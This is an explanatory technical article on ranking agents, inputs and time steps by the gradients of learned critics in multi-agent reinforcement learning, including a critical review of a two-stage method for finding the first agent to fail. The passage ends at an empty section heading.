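# Attribution from the gradients of learned critics: how reliable it is and when its rankings can be trusted

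## How do the gradients of a learned critic become a ranking?

Gradient attribution from critics is a family of methods that rank what mattered most to the behaviour of a system trained by reinforcement learning. They can rank inputs (pixels, sensor readings), moments in an episode, or agents in a team. A critic is a learned function that predicts how well things will go from a given situation. Each method measures how steeply the critic's prediction changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. Engineers use the rankings to debug trained systems and, more recently, to investigate which agent went wrong first when a team fails.

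### States, returns and critics

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each time step, the system is in a state s (such as the positions and speeds of a group of robots) and takes an action a. The environment then produces a new state and a numerical reward r. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

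Rewards need not be differentiable. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a program's running time, which an engineer can measure but which depends on the hardware and has no usable derivative. A neural network that predicts the reward does have a derivative, which makes critics convenient for attribution. But this derivative describes how the network's prediction changes, and only indirectly how the actual reward does, so it should be interpreted with caution.

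A critic can learn two kinds of prediction. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines V(s) as the expected return from state s when the policy chooses every action, and Q(s, a) as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The action a can be one the policy would never choose. In a team, Q(s, a) is the expected return when all the agents follow their current policies from the next step onwards, so it accounts for only a single departure from the policy. If a jammed motor pushes the same way for twenty steps, Q at the first of those steps doesn't account for the other nineteen.

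Nobody can compute V or Q exactly for a problem of any size, so engineers train a network to estimate one of them, and that network is the critic. The usual method is temporal-difference learning. It takes one recorded step, in which action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, and corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action that the current policy picks in the new state, and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the critic's estimate for the next step is 12. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, which is 1.8 above the old estimate. With η = 0.1, the new estimate is 10.18. If the critic is a neural network rather than a table, training adjusts its weights to move the estimate toward the target.

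Part of the target is the critic's own estimate for the next step, which is called bootstrapping. This lets the critic learn before the episode ends, but an error in its estimate for one state can affect its estimates for others. Murphy warns that with neural networks, training may not converge.

Attribution uses the derivatives of the critic with respect to its inputs (the state and the actions), whereas training uses the derivatives with respect to its weights. The update above compares predicted values with target values and has no term for the slope of the prediction along an input.

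### Critics for teams

When several agents learn at once, a critic that takes only one agent's observation and action is unreliable because the other agents' policies keep changing. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) explains that the same action in the same situation then starts to have different results, so the environment shifts from any single agent's standpoint. The paper addresses this by giving the critic every agent's actions. Given the state and all the actions, the probabilities of the next state are the same whatever policies produced those actions.

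A centralised critic takes the global state and the actions of all agents as input. The standard example is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues introduced. Each agent i has a critic Qi(x, a1, …, aN), where x holds the observations of all N agents and possibly further information about the state. Separate critics allow the agents to have different or even conflicting rewards. Each agent also has an actor, the network that carries out its policy, which receives only that agent's own observations. After training, the agents run on their actors alone, but an investigator can still use the critics for attribution.

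MADDPG uses the slopes of its critics to train its actors. If Qi rises as ai rises, training pushes the actor of agent i towards a higher ai, which Jaeger and Geiger describe as following the gradient of Q uphill. The action gradient is the derivative of the critic with respect to an action, at one state and one joint action. Attribution uses the same gradient that trained the actors. However, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) point out in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* that training typically fits only the critic's values and learns the slopes implicitly.

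The word "centralised" describes the critic's inputs. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) stresses that such a critic still estimates the value of the current decentralised policies, with each agent acting on its own information, rather than the value a central controller could achieve. He also reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though its centralised critic is. Newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But MAPPO's critic estimates V, which takes no actions as input, so it has no action gradient. Anyone who wants to rank agents by action gradient must first fit a separate Q to recorded episodes.

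Amato also warns about critics that take the true state as input and ignore the agents' observation histories. When agents see only part of the state, such critics can be arbitrarily wrong. In his example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for it before they open a door. There are only two states, tiger left and tiger right, so a critic that takes only the state can output only two values. Neither value rises as the agents hear more, so listening appears worthless. A ranking built on that critic would assign no blame to an agent that failed because it didn't listen.

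### From slopes to scores

The cost C is −Q, so a higher C is worse. With the state held fixed, the slope for action ai is the partial derivative ∂C/∂ai, the rate at which the cost rises as ai increases and the other actions stay the same. The gradient g is the list of these slopes. Differentiating Q instead of C reverses the sign of each slope but doesn't change its size.

Slopes usually change as the actions change, and the Hessian H describes how. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²C/∂ai∂aj, the rate at which the slope for ai changes as aj increases. The diagonal entries give the curvature of the cost along each action by itself. The off-diagonal entries describe interactions, such as whether a move by agent 2 makes agent 1's action matter more.

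Together these give an approximation of the cost near the actions that the agents took. If each action ai shifts by a small amount δi, the first-order Taylor approximation is

C(a + δ) ≈ C(a) + g1δ1 + g2δ2 + … + gNδN

and the second-order version adds ½ δ·Hδ, half the sum of every Hessian entry times the two shifts it belongs to. A ranking by slopes keeps the first-order part and drops the rest. For a smooth critic that is safe when the shifts are small, because the error shrinks roughly with the square of the shift: halve the shift and about a quarter of the error remains.

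The oldest use of this idea in deep reinforcement learning is to rank inputs by the state gradient, the derivative of the critic with respect to the state or observation. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained a network on Atari games with one branch that estimated V and another that estimated the advantage of each action, which is Q minus V. For the driving game Enduro, they differentiated each branch with respect to the pixels and laid the result over the picture as a heat map. The large derivatives of V fell on the score display and on the road, especially near the horizon where new cars appear. The derivatives of the advantage were small on an empty road and large when a car was immediately in front. This pattern makes sense for driving, but it comes from two time steps of one game, so it illustrates the method without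 testing it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a study of how researchers use such maps, lists the technique as Jacobian saliency.

To rank agents, an investigator splits the action gradient of a centralised critic by agent and scores each agent by the size of its part. If an agent's action is a single number, its score is the absolute value of the slope. Actions often have several components, and the score is then the norm of their slopes. A vehicle that sets both steering and throttle, with slopes of 6 and 8, scores √(6² + 8²) = 10. To first order, the norm is the fastest rate at which the agent could change the critic's estimate per unit of movement in its action. The norm has no sign, so an agent whose small adjustment would have helped a great deal scores the same as one whose small adjustment would have done equal harm. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement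 Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this norm to measure influence in a method for finding the agent where a failure began.

The same gradients can also rank time steps. The investigator computes the norm of the state gradient or the action gradient at every step of an episode and sorts the steps by that norm. Each score comes from a different state and joint action, so the comparison depends on the critic's gradients being accurate at many points.

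All the rankings of agents assume that an action can change by a small amount. A steering angle can, but a choice between "attack" and "retreat" has no intermediate values, so there is no derivative to take. Shefin and colleagues therefore replace the choice with a continuous mixture of the options when they take derivatives.

### Two agents and one cost

A small example shows the ranking of agents at work. Two agents each choose one number. In the state under investigation the cost is

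C(a1, a2) = 3a1 + a2²

and the agents chose a1 = 0 and a2 = 1, which gives a cost of 1. The slope for agent 1 is 3, wherever a1 stands. The slope for agent 2 is 2a2, which equals 2 at the action it took. Agent 1 therefore ranks first and agent 2 second.

The Hessian's only nonzero entry is the 2 for agent 2's own curvature, so the agents don't interact and only agent 2's slope changes as its action moves. Raising a1 by 0.1 increases the cost by exactly 0.3. Raising a2 by 0.1 increases it by 0.21, where the first-order approximation gives 0.2. The ranking is right for changes of this size.

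In a real system, the slopes come from backpropagation, the procedure also used to train neural networks. It computes the derivatives of one output with respect to all the inputs in a single backward pass through the network. One pass through a shared critic therefore scores every agent at a time step, however many there are. MADDPG has separate critics, so it takes one pass for each. The investigator needs the critic and a log of the states and actions, but doesn't have to run the system again.

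The direct alternative is a replay test, in which the investigator reruns the episode with one action changed and compares the outcomes. This requires a simulator, or some other way to return to the same state, and a separate run for each alternative action. Testing four alternatives for each of five agents at each of fifty time steps takes 1,000 runs, and each run must be repeated if chance affects the outcome. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) measures an agent's importance by how much the team's reward changes when random actions replace the agent's own, and it uses 500 runs of the game just to estimate the team's average reward before any actions are replaced.

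Some methods compare the critic's outputs before and after a change to its input. The importance score in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares Q for the action an agent took with Q for an altered action, holding the other agents' actions fixed. This requires one new critic evaluation per alternative, with no derivative or rerun, but it relies on the critic's accuracy as much as a gradient does. Images can require many evaluations. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), the score of a patch is the squared change in V when the patch is perturbed, and the researchers computed it only at every fifth pixel to save time.

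The gradient takes the least computation of the available scores, but agent 1's first place is open to doubt for four reasons. The slopes of the trained critic might not be close to the slopes of the true expected return. Agent 1 might not come first if engineers recorded its action in different units. Another critic might fit the training data equally well and rank agent 2 first. Finally, a different choice by agent 1 might not have changed the outcome more than a different choice by agent 2.

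## How have critic gradients been used to find which agent failed first?

When one agent in a team goes wrong, the others react to it, and soon several are behaving badly. Investigators want to find Patient-0, the agent that failed first. Shefin and colleagues (AAMAS 2026) believe their method is the first that both finds Patient-0 in a team trained by reinforcement learning and traces how the failure spread.

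A sensitive agent can become unstable before the teammate that caused the problem, which the paper calls a downstream-first failure. Blaming the first agent to become unstable can therefore be wrong, so the method has two stages. Stage 1 uses only the agents' policies to identify the first to become unstable. Stage 2 uses critic gradients to check whether that agent was reacting to another agent. Both stages assume that each failure starts in a single agent.

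### Stage 1: a test of each policy

Stage 1 needs no critic. At each time step it takes the action a* that an agent's policy currently favours and computes

J(o) = −log π(a* | o)

where π(a* | o) is the probability that the policy gives to a* when the agent's observation is o. J is close to 0 when the policy is nearly certain and grows as its commitment weakens. The test then shifts the observation by a small amount η, keeps a* fixed, and measures how far the new J differs from what its slope predicted:

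R = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o)·η]

This difference is the Taylor remainder, which for a small shift is roughly half the curvature of J along η times the squared length of the shift.

Suppose a policy gives its favoured action a probability of 0.8, so J is 0.22. The slope predicts that the shift will raise J by 0.05, to 0.27. The probability actually drops to 0.7, which makes J 0.36 and leaves a remainder of about 0.08. A remainder far outside the agent's usual range suggests that small changes in its observations could now change its actions.

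The test comes from *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023). They record the mean and standard deviation of R while an agent runs undisturbed, then flag any later state where R is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from that mean. Each check takes one gradient and two evaluations of the policy. Shefin and colleagues build a similar profile for every agent from fault-free episodes and treat the agent that leaves its normal range earliest as the first candidate for Patient-0.

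Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen designed the test for a different problem, detecting when an attacker has altered the images that a single Atari-playing agent receives. They argue that the attacker's search limits how much J can curve downwards at an altered image. The attacker searches near the real image for one that makes the policy prefer another action, with a penalty for distance from the original. If the search ends at a local minimum of that combined objective, the objective can't curve downwards in any direction, so J can curve downwards only as much as the penalty curves upwards. Ordinary images have no such limit, and in the experiments R was generally negative for them and clearly higher for altered ones. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the test caught 99.4% to 100% of the images altered by a simple one-step attack across seven games, and 71.3% to 98.8% of those altered by the stronger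 Carlini-Wagner attack.

In the multi-agent experiments, the attacker replaces actions rather than optimising observations, so the theorem about local minima doesn't apply and the evidence for Stage 1 is its detection results. Shefin and colleagues argue that a deviation by one agent changes what its teammates observe, which can push their policies into fragile regions. The attacked agent's policy is intact, so its remainder changes only after the forced action has altered what it observes. This delay is one reason a teammate can be flagged first.

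### Stage 2: tracing the failure upstream

Stage 2 asks how strongly each agent j could have affected the agent i that raised the alarm. It differentiates agent i's critic cost, Ci, with respect to agent j's action. The result is a gradient g, whose norm is the influence magnitude G. The method also computes the directional curvature

D = g·Hg

where H holds the second derivatives of Ci with respect to agent j's action. D equals G² times the curvature of the cost along the gradient. If D is positive, the cost rises faster and faster as agent j moves in the direction that hurts agent i most, and Shefin and colleagues call the influence accelerating. If D is negative, the rise levels off. A program can obtain Hg with an extra backward pass, without computing the whole Hessian.

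In the two-agent example, G and D rank the agents differently. Suppose a third agent has failed and its critic cost is 3a1 + a2². Agent 1 has G = 3, but its slope is constant, so D = 3 × 0 × 3 = 0. Agent 2 has G = 2 and D = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A small movement by agent 1 can do more harm, but only agent 2's influence counts as accelerating.

D describes how the expected return curves as one action changes at one time step. This is narrower than the amplification in the domino picture, because D doesn't measure how a disturbance grows as it passes from agent to agent. D is also zero whenever the slope is constant, even if the slope is large enough for a small deviation to have a large effect.

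The traceback starts from the agent that Stage 1 flagged and looks at a short window of time steps ending at the alarm. For every other agent j it adds up

I(j→i) = Σ ω · [1 if D > 0, otherwise 0] · |Rj − mean Rj|

where ω gives recent steps more weight and Rj is agent j's Taylor remainder from Stage 1. The search moves to the agent with the highest total and repeats the calculation from there, using the same window. It stops when the highest total is negligible or when it would return to an agent it has already visited. The agent at the end of the chain becomes the new candidate for Patient-0.

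Suppose the alarm came from agent 1 and the window has three equally weighted steps. Agent 2's remainder was 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 away from its mean, and D was positive at the last two steps, so its total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Agent 3's remainder was 0.6 away from its mean at every step, but D was positive only at the first, so its total is 0.6. The search moves to agent 2, which has the larger total. Without the condition on D, the totals would be 0.9 and 1.8, and the search would move to agent 3.

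The formula uses the critic only to decide whether D is positive. It doesn't use G or the size of D, so the search would still choose agent 2 even if agent 3's slopes were a hundred times steeper than agent 2's. All the magnitudes come from the policies, through Stage 1. The traceback therefore isn't the kind of action-gradient ranking introduced earlier, and its success or failure is weak evidence of whether such rankings work.

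It depends on the critic's second derivatives having the right sign. A critic built from ReLU units, a common component of neural networks, is piecewise linear in its inputs, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and D would never be positive. The paper's main text doesn't specify which units the critics use. It also doesn't define "negligible", although that cutoff controls how readily the search abandons an agent that Stage 1 identified correctly.

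### The contagion graph

Shefin and colleagues also draw a contagion graph, in which the nodes are agents and an arrow from j to k means that j's failure contributed to k's. To choose the arrows they use a different score:

S(j→k) = Σ ω · max(D, 0) · G

An arrow stays in the graph if its score is at least some fraction, for example half, of the highest score among the arrows into k. This test depends heavily on the critic's magnitudes. In the two-agent example, with one time step and ω = 1, agent 1 scores 0 and agent 2 scores 8 × 2 = 16. S multiplies three slopes by a curvature, so it is very sensitive to the units of the actions. The main text doesn't explain the tilde on the D in this formula, and if the tilde stands for some rescaling, the scores would change.

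Each arrow has three labels: the influence score, which is the average of G over the window; the critical rate, which is the percentage of steps at which G was high and D positive; and the time between the two agents' alarms. Each node shows its instability occupancy, the number of steps that agent's policy stayed unstable.

The formulas and the published graphs use different time windows. In the formulas, the window for an arrow from j to k opens at j's alarm and closes at k's, so the arrow requires j to have raised its alarm first. In a downstream-first failure, the true source raises its alarm later or not at all, so the formulas would omit the arrow from the source to the downstream agent. The published graphs avoid this problem by using the last five steps before the downstream agent's alarm.

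One of those graphs covers a team of five in which the researchers attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 set off the alarm at step 7, agents 0 and 2 showed smaller rises, and agent 3's remainder stayed fairly low, but the traceback still correctly ended at agent 3. This is a little surprising because the formula for I favours agents with large deviations. The paper's summary of the case describes the method as weighting by sensitivity, which the printed algorithm doesn't do, so the code used to produce the results may differ from the printed version.

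### A critic for teams trained without one

The experiments cover two training methods, MADDPG and HATRPO. MADDPG already produces the critics that Stage 2 needs. HATRPO, which limits how far each update can change an agent's policy, learns only a state-value function, V, so Shefin and colleagues fit a separate action-value function, Q, after training and call it a probe critic. They record episodes with the policies frozen, then train a small network to predict returns from the state and all the agents' actions, using either observed returns or temporal-difference targets.

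The probe critic plays no part in controlling the agents and learns only from actions the trained policies took, which may be a narrow sample. The paper attributes HATRPO's better results partly to stable critics, and attributes that stability to features of HATRPO's training such as its limits on updates. But those limits did not apply to the probe critic and could have affected it only through the recorded episodes.

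### How often did it find the right agent?

The researchers tested both kinds of team in two environments. In Simple Spread, three or five agents share a reward for moving close to landmarks. In the StarCraft II scenario 3s_vs_3z, three agents fight three enemy units. They used 500 base episodes for each Simple Spread team size and 100 for StarCraft. They created failures with a worst-action attack, which replaces an agent's chosen action with a harmful one, so the attacked agent is by definition the correct answer.

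The Stage 1 accuracy, correction rate and combined accuracy in the table below come from the paper. The correction rate is the share of downstream-first mistakes that Stage 2 corrected. The paper gives no chance level for this rate, so the last column adds a rough one, calculated as the probability of picking the attacked agent at random after excluding the wrongly flagged agent.

| Team | Training | Stage 1 accuracy | Correction rate | Combined accuracy | Random pick |
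|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% | 50% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% | 25% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% | 25% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 50% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% | 50% |

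The range of 88.2% to 99.4% is the combined accuracy, and Stage 1, which uses no critic, accounts for all but 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points of it. The correction rates are more informative about critic gradients, and they are 15 to 24 points above a random pick. This comparison is strict in one respect, because the random pick uses the information that Stage 1 was wrong, which the traceback doesn't have.

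Even so, the margin may not come from the critic. The traceback also uses each agent's deviation from Stage 1, and an attacked agent may well deviate more than teammates that weren't attacked. Running the same traceback without the condition D > 0 would test this. If it corrected about as many mistakes, the critic would be adding nothing, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

Shefin and colleagues attribute the differences in correction rate to how tightly the agents depend on each other. StarCraft units have to coordinate their fire, whereas agents in Simple Spread influence each other more weakly and diffusely. The results for three-agent teams give this explanation little support, since the StarCraft rates are only 1 to 4 points higher than the Simple Spread rates. The much lower rate of 40.1% comes from a five-agent team, where there are more wrong agents to choose from.

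Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The correction rates for StarCraft are 70.8% to 76.9% in the text, but the table has 67.7% in place of 76.9%. The table's figure is more plausible, because correcting 67.7% of the 5.2% of cases that Stage 1 missed gives the combined 98.3%. Stage 2 also improves the MADDPG results by 4.7 to 8.2 points in the text, but the gains in the table are 2.9, 4.7 and 4.2.

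The StarCraft figures for MADDPG are harder to reconcile. Stage 1 missed 16% of cases, and correcting 70.8% of those would bring the total to about 95%, well above the reported 88.2%. Perhaps Stage 1 raised no alarm in many of the missed cases, leaving Stage 2 with nothing to correct, or perhaps the traceback sometimes moved away from an agent that Stage 1 had identified correctly. The paper lists the traceback's own accuracy among its measures, which would help to explain the gap, but the results table omits it.

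The paper doesn't compare the method with any alternative, on the grounds that earlier detectors look for anomalies and aren't designed to identify the first agent to fail. However, if the log records the executed actions, an investigator could usually find the target of a worst-action attack without gradients, by computing what each policy would have chosen and seeing which agent did something else. Stage 1 already requires the policies and observations needed for this check. The check wouldn't help when a policy itself chooses badly, for example because of a faulty sensor or poor training, but the experiments include no such failures.

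The attack also determines the correct answer in advance, even if the team would have failed without it. By contrast, *AgenTracer*, which studies teams of language-model agents, labels the responsible agent in failed runs by counterfactual replay as well as by injecting faults.

### Do attacks at "critical" moments do more damage?

A second experiment tests the critic gradients more directly. For each ordered pair of agents, the researchers pick two moments in the same episode, a critical one when agent j has a high G with respect to agent i and D is positive, and a robust one when G is low and D is zero or negative. At each moment, they replace agent j's action with an attack of the same strength, then compare what happens over windows of equal length. This produced 6,000 altered runs for Simple Spread with three agents, 20,000 with five, and 1,200 for StarCraft.

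The next table shows how often the attack at the critical moment did more damage, as measured by instability occupancy and by two cumulative measures, one based on the drop in reward and the other on the drop in the critic's Q. If the gradients carried no information, each figure would be about 50%.

| Team | Training | Instability occupancy | Drop in reward | Drop in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
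| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3% | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4% | 56.6% | 72.1% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 54.5% | 47.7% | 53.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 59.7% | 52.7% | 45.7% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that instability occupancy reveals vulnerabilities that reward and Q miss. They say it beats those two measures by more than 20 points in most cases, but it does so in only 5 of the 12 comparisons in the table. They also call it decisively above chance, which is too strong for the MADDPG team in StarCraft. The 54.5% there, from about 600 pairs of runs, is only about two standard errors above 50%, and less than that if pairs from the same episode tend to have similar results.

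A more sceptical interpretation is that one gradient statistic is predicting another. Instability occupancy counts the steps at which the Taylor remainder is abnormal, and the remainder comes from the curvature of a policy. The experiment shows that the critic's derivatives help predict when that policy will become unstable. This is a real finding, since the policy and the critic are different networks and the researchers carried out the attacks. But most investigators want to know whether the team does worse, and on that question the agreement is between 47.7% and 62.3%, with four of the six figures within three points of the 50% expected by chance.

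Reward is admittedly a crude measure of one agent's effect on another, because the whole team shares it and the effect of a single bad action on one teammate may be lost among everything else that happens. Comparing agent i's actions or path with those in an undisturbed run from the same state would be more informative. It would measure agent j's effect on agent i without relying on reward or the policy's curvature.

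The design also varies G and D together. Critical moments have a high G and a positive D, while robust moments have neither, so the results can't show which of the two matters. Separating them would also require attacks at moments with high G and non-positive D, and at moments with low G and positive D. This matters because the traceback uses only the sign of D. If G alone produced the results in the table, they would support rankings by action gradient but not the traceback.

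The paper acknowledges that its method assumes a single source of failure, needs a critic that is differentiable in the actions, is sensitive to the choice of thresholds and time windows, and requires extra computation for gradients and Hessian products. The method also assumes that the critic's gradients roughly match the agents' real influence on one another. The main text calls this assumption mild and leaves the formal argument to an appendix, but everything that Stage 2 adds depends on it, and a critic can violate it while still predicting returns accurately.

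## Does a critic that predicts returns well have accurate slopes?

A critic that predicts returns well does not necessarily have accurate slopes. Standard training reduces only value error, which is the critic's error in the predicted return. Slope error, its error in the derivative of that return, can be large enough to reverse a ranking even when value error is tiny.

### A small ripple with a steep slope

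In the two-agent example the true cost is 3a1 + a2², and the slopes at the recorded actions are 3 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. Suppose the trained critic has instead learned

Ĉ(a1, a2) = 3a1 + a2² + 0.01 sin(500(a2 − 1))

The sine term is never larger than 0.01, so the predicted cost is within 0.01 of the true cost at every joint action. At the recorded action, a2 = 1, the sine term is zero and the prediction is exact. But the term's derivative, 5 cos(500(a2 − 1)), equals 5 there. The critic's slope for agent 2 is therefore 7, which moves agent 2 into first place. If the sine term's sign were reversed, the slope would be −3, which would tie the two agents and wrongly imply that raising a2 lowers the cost.

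A ripple of height h and frequency k changes the slope by up to h × k. Halving the height while quadrupling the frequency halves the value error and doubles the slope error, so a small value error alone does not limit the slope error. A real critic is unlikely to have very fast ripples, but slower ones also matter. One with height 0.2 and frequency 10 changes the slope by up to 2, and an engineer would hardly notice a value error of 0.2 in returns that run to hundreds.

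The ripple distorts the estimated effect of a2 much less over larger steps. If a2 rises by 0.1, the faulty critic predicts a cost increase of 0.207, close to the true 0.21, whereas multiplying its slope of 7 by the step would give 0.7.

Limited data can also leave the slopes undetermined. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, illustrate this by fitting curves to a finite number of points on the function 1/(25x² + 1). A curve that passes through every point can still have the wrong slopes there. For instance, the degree-10 polynomial through eleven evenly spaced points from x = −1 to x = 1 has a slope of about −79 at x = 1, where the function's slope is −0.07.

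A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, makes this worse. Its records contain only one action per state, and any slope is consistent with a single action. Engineers add small random changes to the actions during training, but these constrain the slopes only weakly. If the actions vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a critic with a slope of 0 where the true slope is 3 adds only (3 × 0.1)² = 0.09 to the mean squared value error. Noise in the returns can easily hide an error that small, and the slopes are even harder to learn if several agents' actions vary together.

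### What the policy gradient requires of a critic

The slopes matter to training because of the deterministic policy gradient theorem, which David Silver and colleagues proved in 2014. Let J(θ) be the expected return of a deterministic policy πθ with weights θ. The theorem states that

∇θJ = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇θπθ(s) · ∇aQ(s, a) ], with a = πθ(s)

Here E is an average over the states that the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and Q is the true expected return under the policy. The factor ∇θπθ(s) describes how the action changes as the weights change. The formula uses the action gradient, ∇aQ, but not the value of Q.

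In practice a critic replaces the true Q, so the computed gradient may differ from the true policy gradient. Silver and colleagues found two conditions under which the gradients are equal, and Saglam and Kalogerias restate them. First, the critic's slope at the policy's action must equal ∇θπθ(s)ᵀω, a linear function of a weight vector ω. Second, ω must minimise the mean squared difference between the critic's slope and the true Q's slope over the states visited. A critic that meets both conditions is called compatible with the policy.

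Even a compatible critic can have the wrong slope in every state. If a policy outputs the same number θ everywhere, then ∇θπθ(s) = 1, and a compatible critic must have the same slope ω in every state. If the true slopes are 1 and 5 in two equally common states, the best fit is ω = 3. The policy gradient is exact because the average slope is right, but the slope is off by 2 in both states. *Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems* (2026) makes the general point for continuous-time problems that an exact critic is sufficient but not necessary for an unbiased policy gradient.

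Neural-network critics generally don't meet the linearity condition. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) warns that the standard compatible critic has serious problems with deep policies. It modifies temporal-difference learning to estimate the gradient directly, using random perturbations.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski show what happens when a critic Q̂ isn't compatible. Their Proposition 3.1 bounds the error in the policy gradient:

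‖∇θJ − ∇̂θJ‖ ≤ L/(1 − γ) · E‖∇a(Q − Q̂)‖

The constant L limits how fast the policy's actions change with its weights, and the average is again over the states visited. The right-hand side contains the slope error, not the value error. With a discount factor of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the guarantee is loose unless the slopes are very accurate. Small slope errors ensure a good policy gradient, but large ones may cancel in the average, so a good policy gradient doesn't imply small slope errors.

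### How large are the slope errors in trained critics?

Few researchers have compared a critic's action gradient with the true one, because computing the true gradient requires a differentiable environment. D'Oro and Jaśkowski did so on Pendulum, a simple simulated control task. They fixed a randomly initialised policy and trained only its critic. At each step they computed the true action gradient by differentiating the discounted rewards over the rest of the episode. They report that the critic trained by ordinary temporal-difference learning "completely fails" to predict this gradient.

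An alternative, MAGE (model-based action-gradient estimator), did learn the slopes. It differentiates the temporal-difference error with respect to the action and trains the critic to make that derivative small. This requires the derivative of the next state with respect to the action, which MAGE normally takes from a learned model of the environment. Minimising the derivative alone led to degenerate solutions, so MAGE keeps the ordinary value error as a second term in the loss. Training takes about twice as long as for a comparable method that fits only values.

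The Pendulum test is direct evidence that ordinary training can produce bad slopes, but it covers four runs on one task, with a policy that had learned nothing. MAGE also had an advantage in this test because it used the simulator's exact derivatives instead of a learned model's.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, reported that learned value functions fit the true ones poorly and that estimated policy gradients correlate poorly with the true gradient. According to *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), they found that the gradient estimates worsened as training went on or the task became more complex. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, tried to improve such estimates by searching perturbed copies of the value network for one that fit better. The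 gradients in these papers are taken with respect to the policy's weights, so the results bear only indirectly on the action gradients used for attribution.

Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier (2025) report the clearest numbers in *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning*. Sobolev training fits a function's values and its derivatives together. In their test problem, the state s and the action a are single numbers between −1 and 1, the action becomes the next state, and the reward is 0.2a − (a − s)². They trained a six-parameter quadratic critic and a neural network, each with and without the derivative terms, and compared them with a reference solution. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over five runs.

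| Critic | Trained on | Value error | Slope error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Values only | 0.0410 | 0.193 |
| Quadratic | Values and slopes | 0.0105 | 0.0316 |
| Neural network | Values only | 0.0445 | 0.433 |
| Neural network | Values and slopes | 0.0125 | 0.0214 |

The two critics trained on values alone have nearly the same value error, but the neural network's slope error is more than twice the other's. Adding the derivative terms cut the network's value error by a factor of 3.6 and its slope error by a factor of 20. The training data covered the states and actions evenly, which is more favourable than data recorded from a trained team.

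The reference solution may be wrong. Schramm and colleagues describe the best action as s + 1, clipped to the allowed range. From s = 0, that rule moves directly to 1 and gives a return of 1.0 at their discount factor of 0.9. Moving to 0.5 first and then to 1 gives 1.425, so the clipped rule isn't optimal. If they computed the reference slopes from it, the errors in the table are measured against the wrong function.

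They also trained critics for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The derivative terms made early learning faster and smoother, but overall returns were comparable. They didn't report slope errors for Ant.

Randomness makes slopes harder to learn. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, note that when the return is random, so is its action gradient. Their critic learns a joint distribution of the return and this gradient, and they extend Proposition 3.1 to this case. Their main evidence compares returns rather than slope errors. When they rescaled each episode's observations by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, MAGE's returns dropped severely on two of six simulated robots, while their method beat every competitor on three.

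Their theory also helps to explain why bootstrapping works better for values than for slopes. Each exact update multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, but the bound for slopes is γκ, where κ depends on how sharply the next state and the policy respond to small changes. If γ is 0.99, the slope error is guaranteed to shrink only when κ is below about 1.01. A robot near a collision or a loss of balance may respond far more sharply than that. Lowering γ enough would restore the guarantee, but it would also change the return that the critic predicts.

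*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (Qi, 2025) therefore treats the gradient of a learned value function as uncertain in its own right. In its control problem, an adversary can alter the gradient by any vector up to a chosen length. By the same idea, a ranking is safe only if the gradient error is shorter than the smallest error that would produce a tie. In the two-agent example, with slopes of 3 and 2, that smallest error takes 0.5 from the first slope and adds 0.5 to the second, a vector of length 0.71.

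### Averaging over nearby actions

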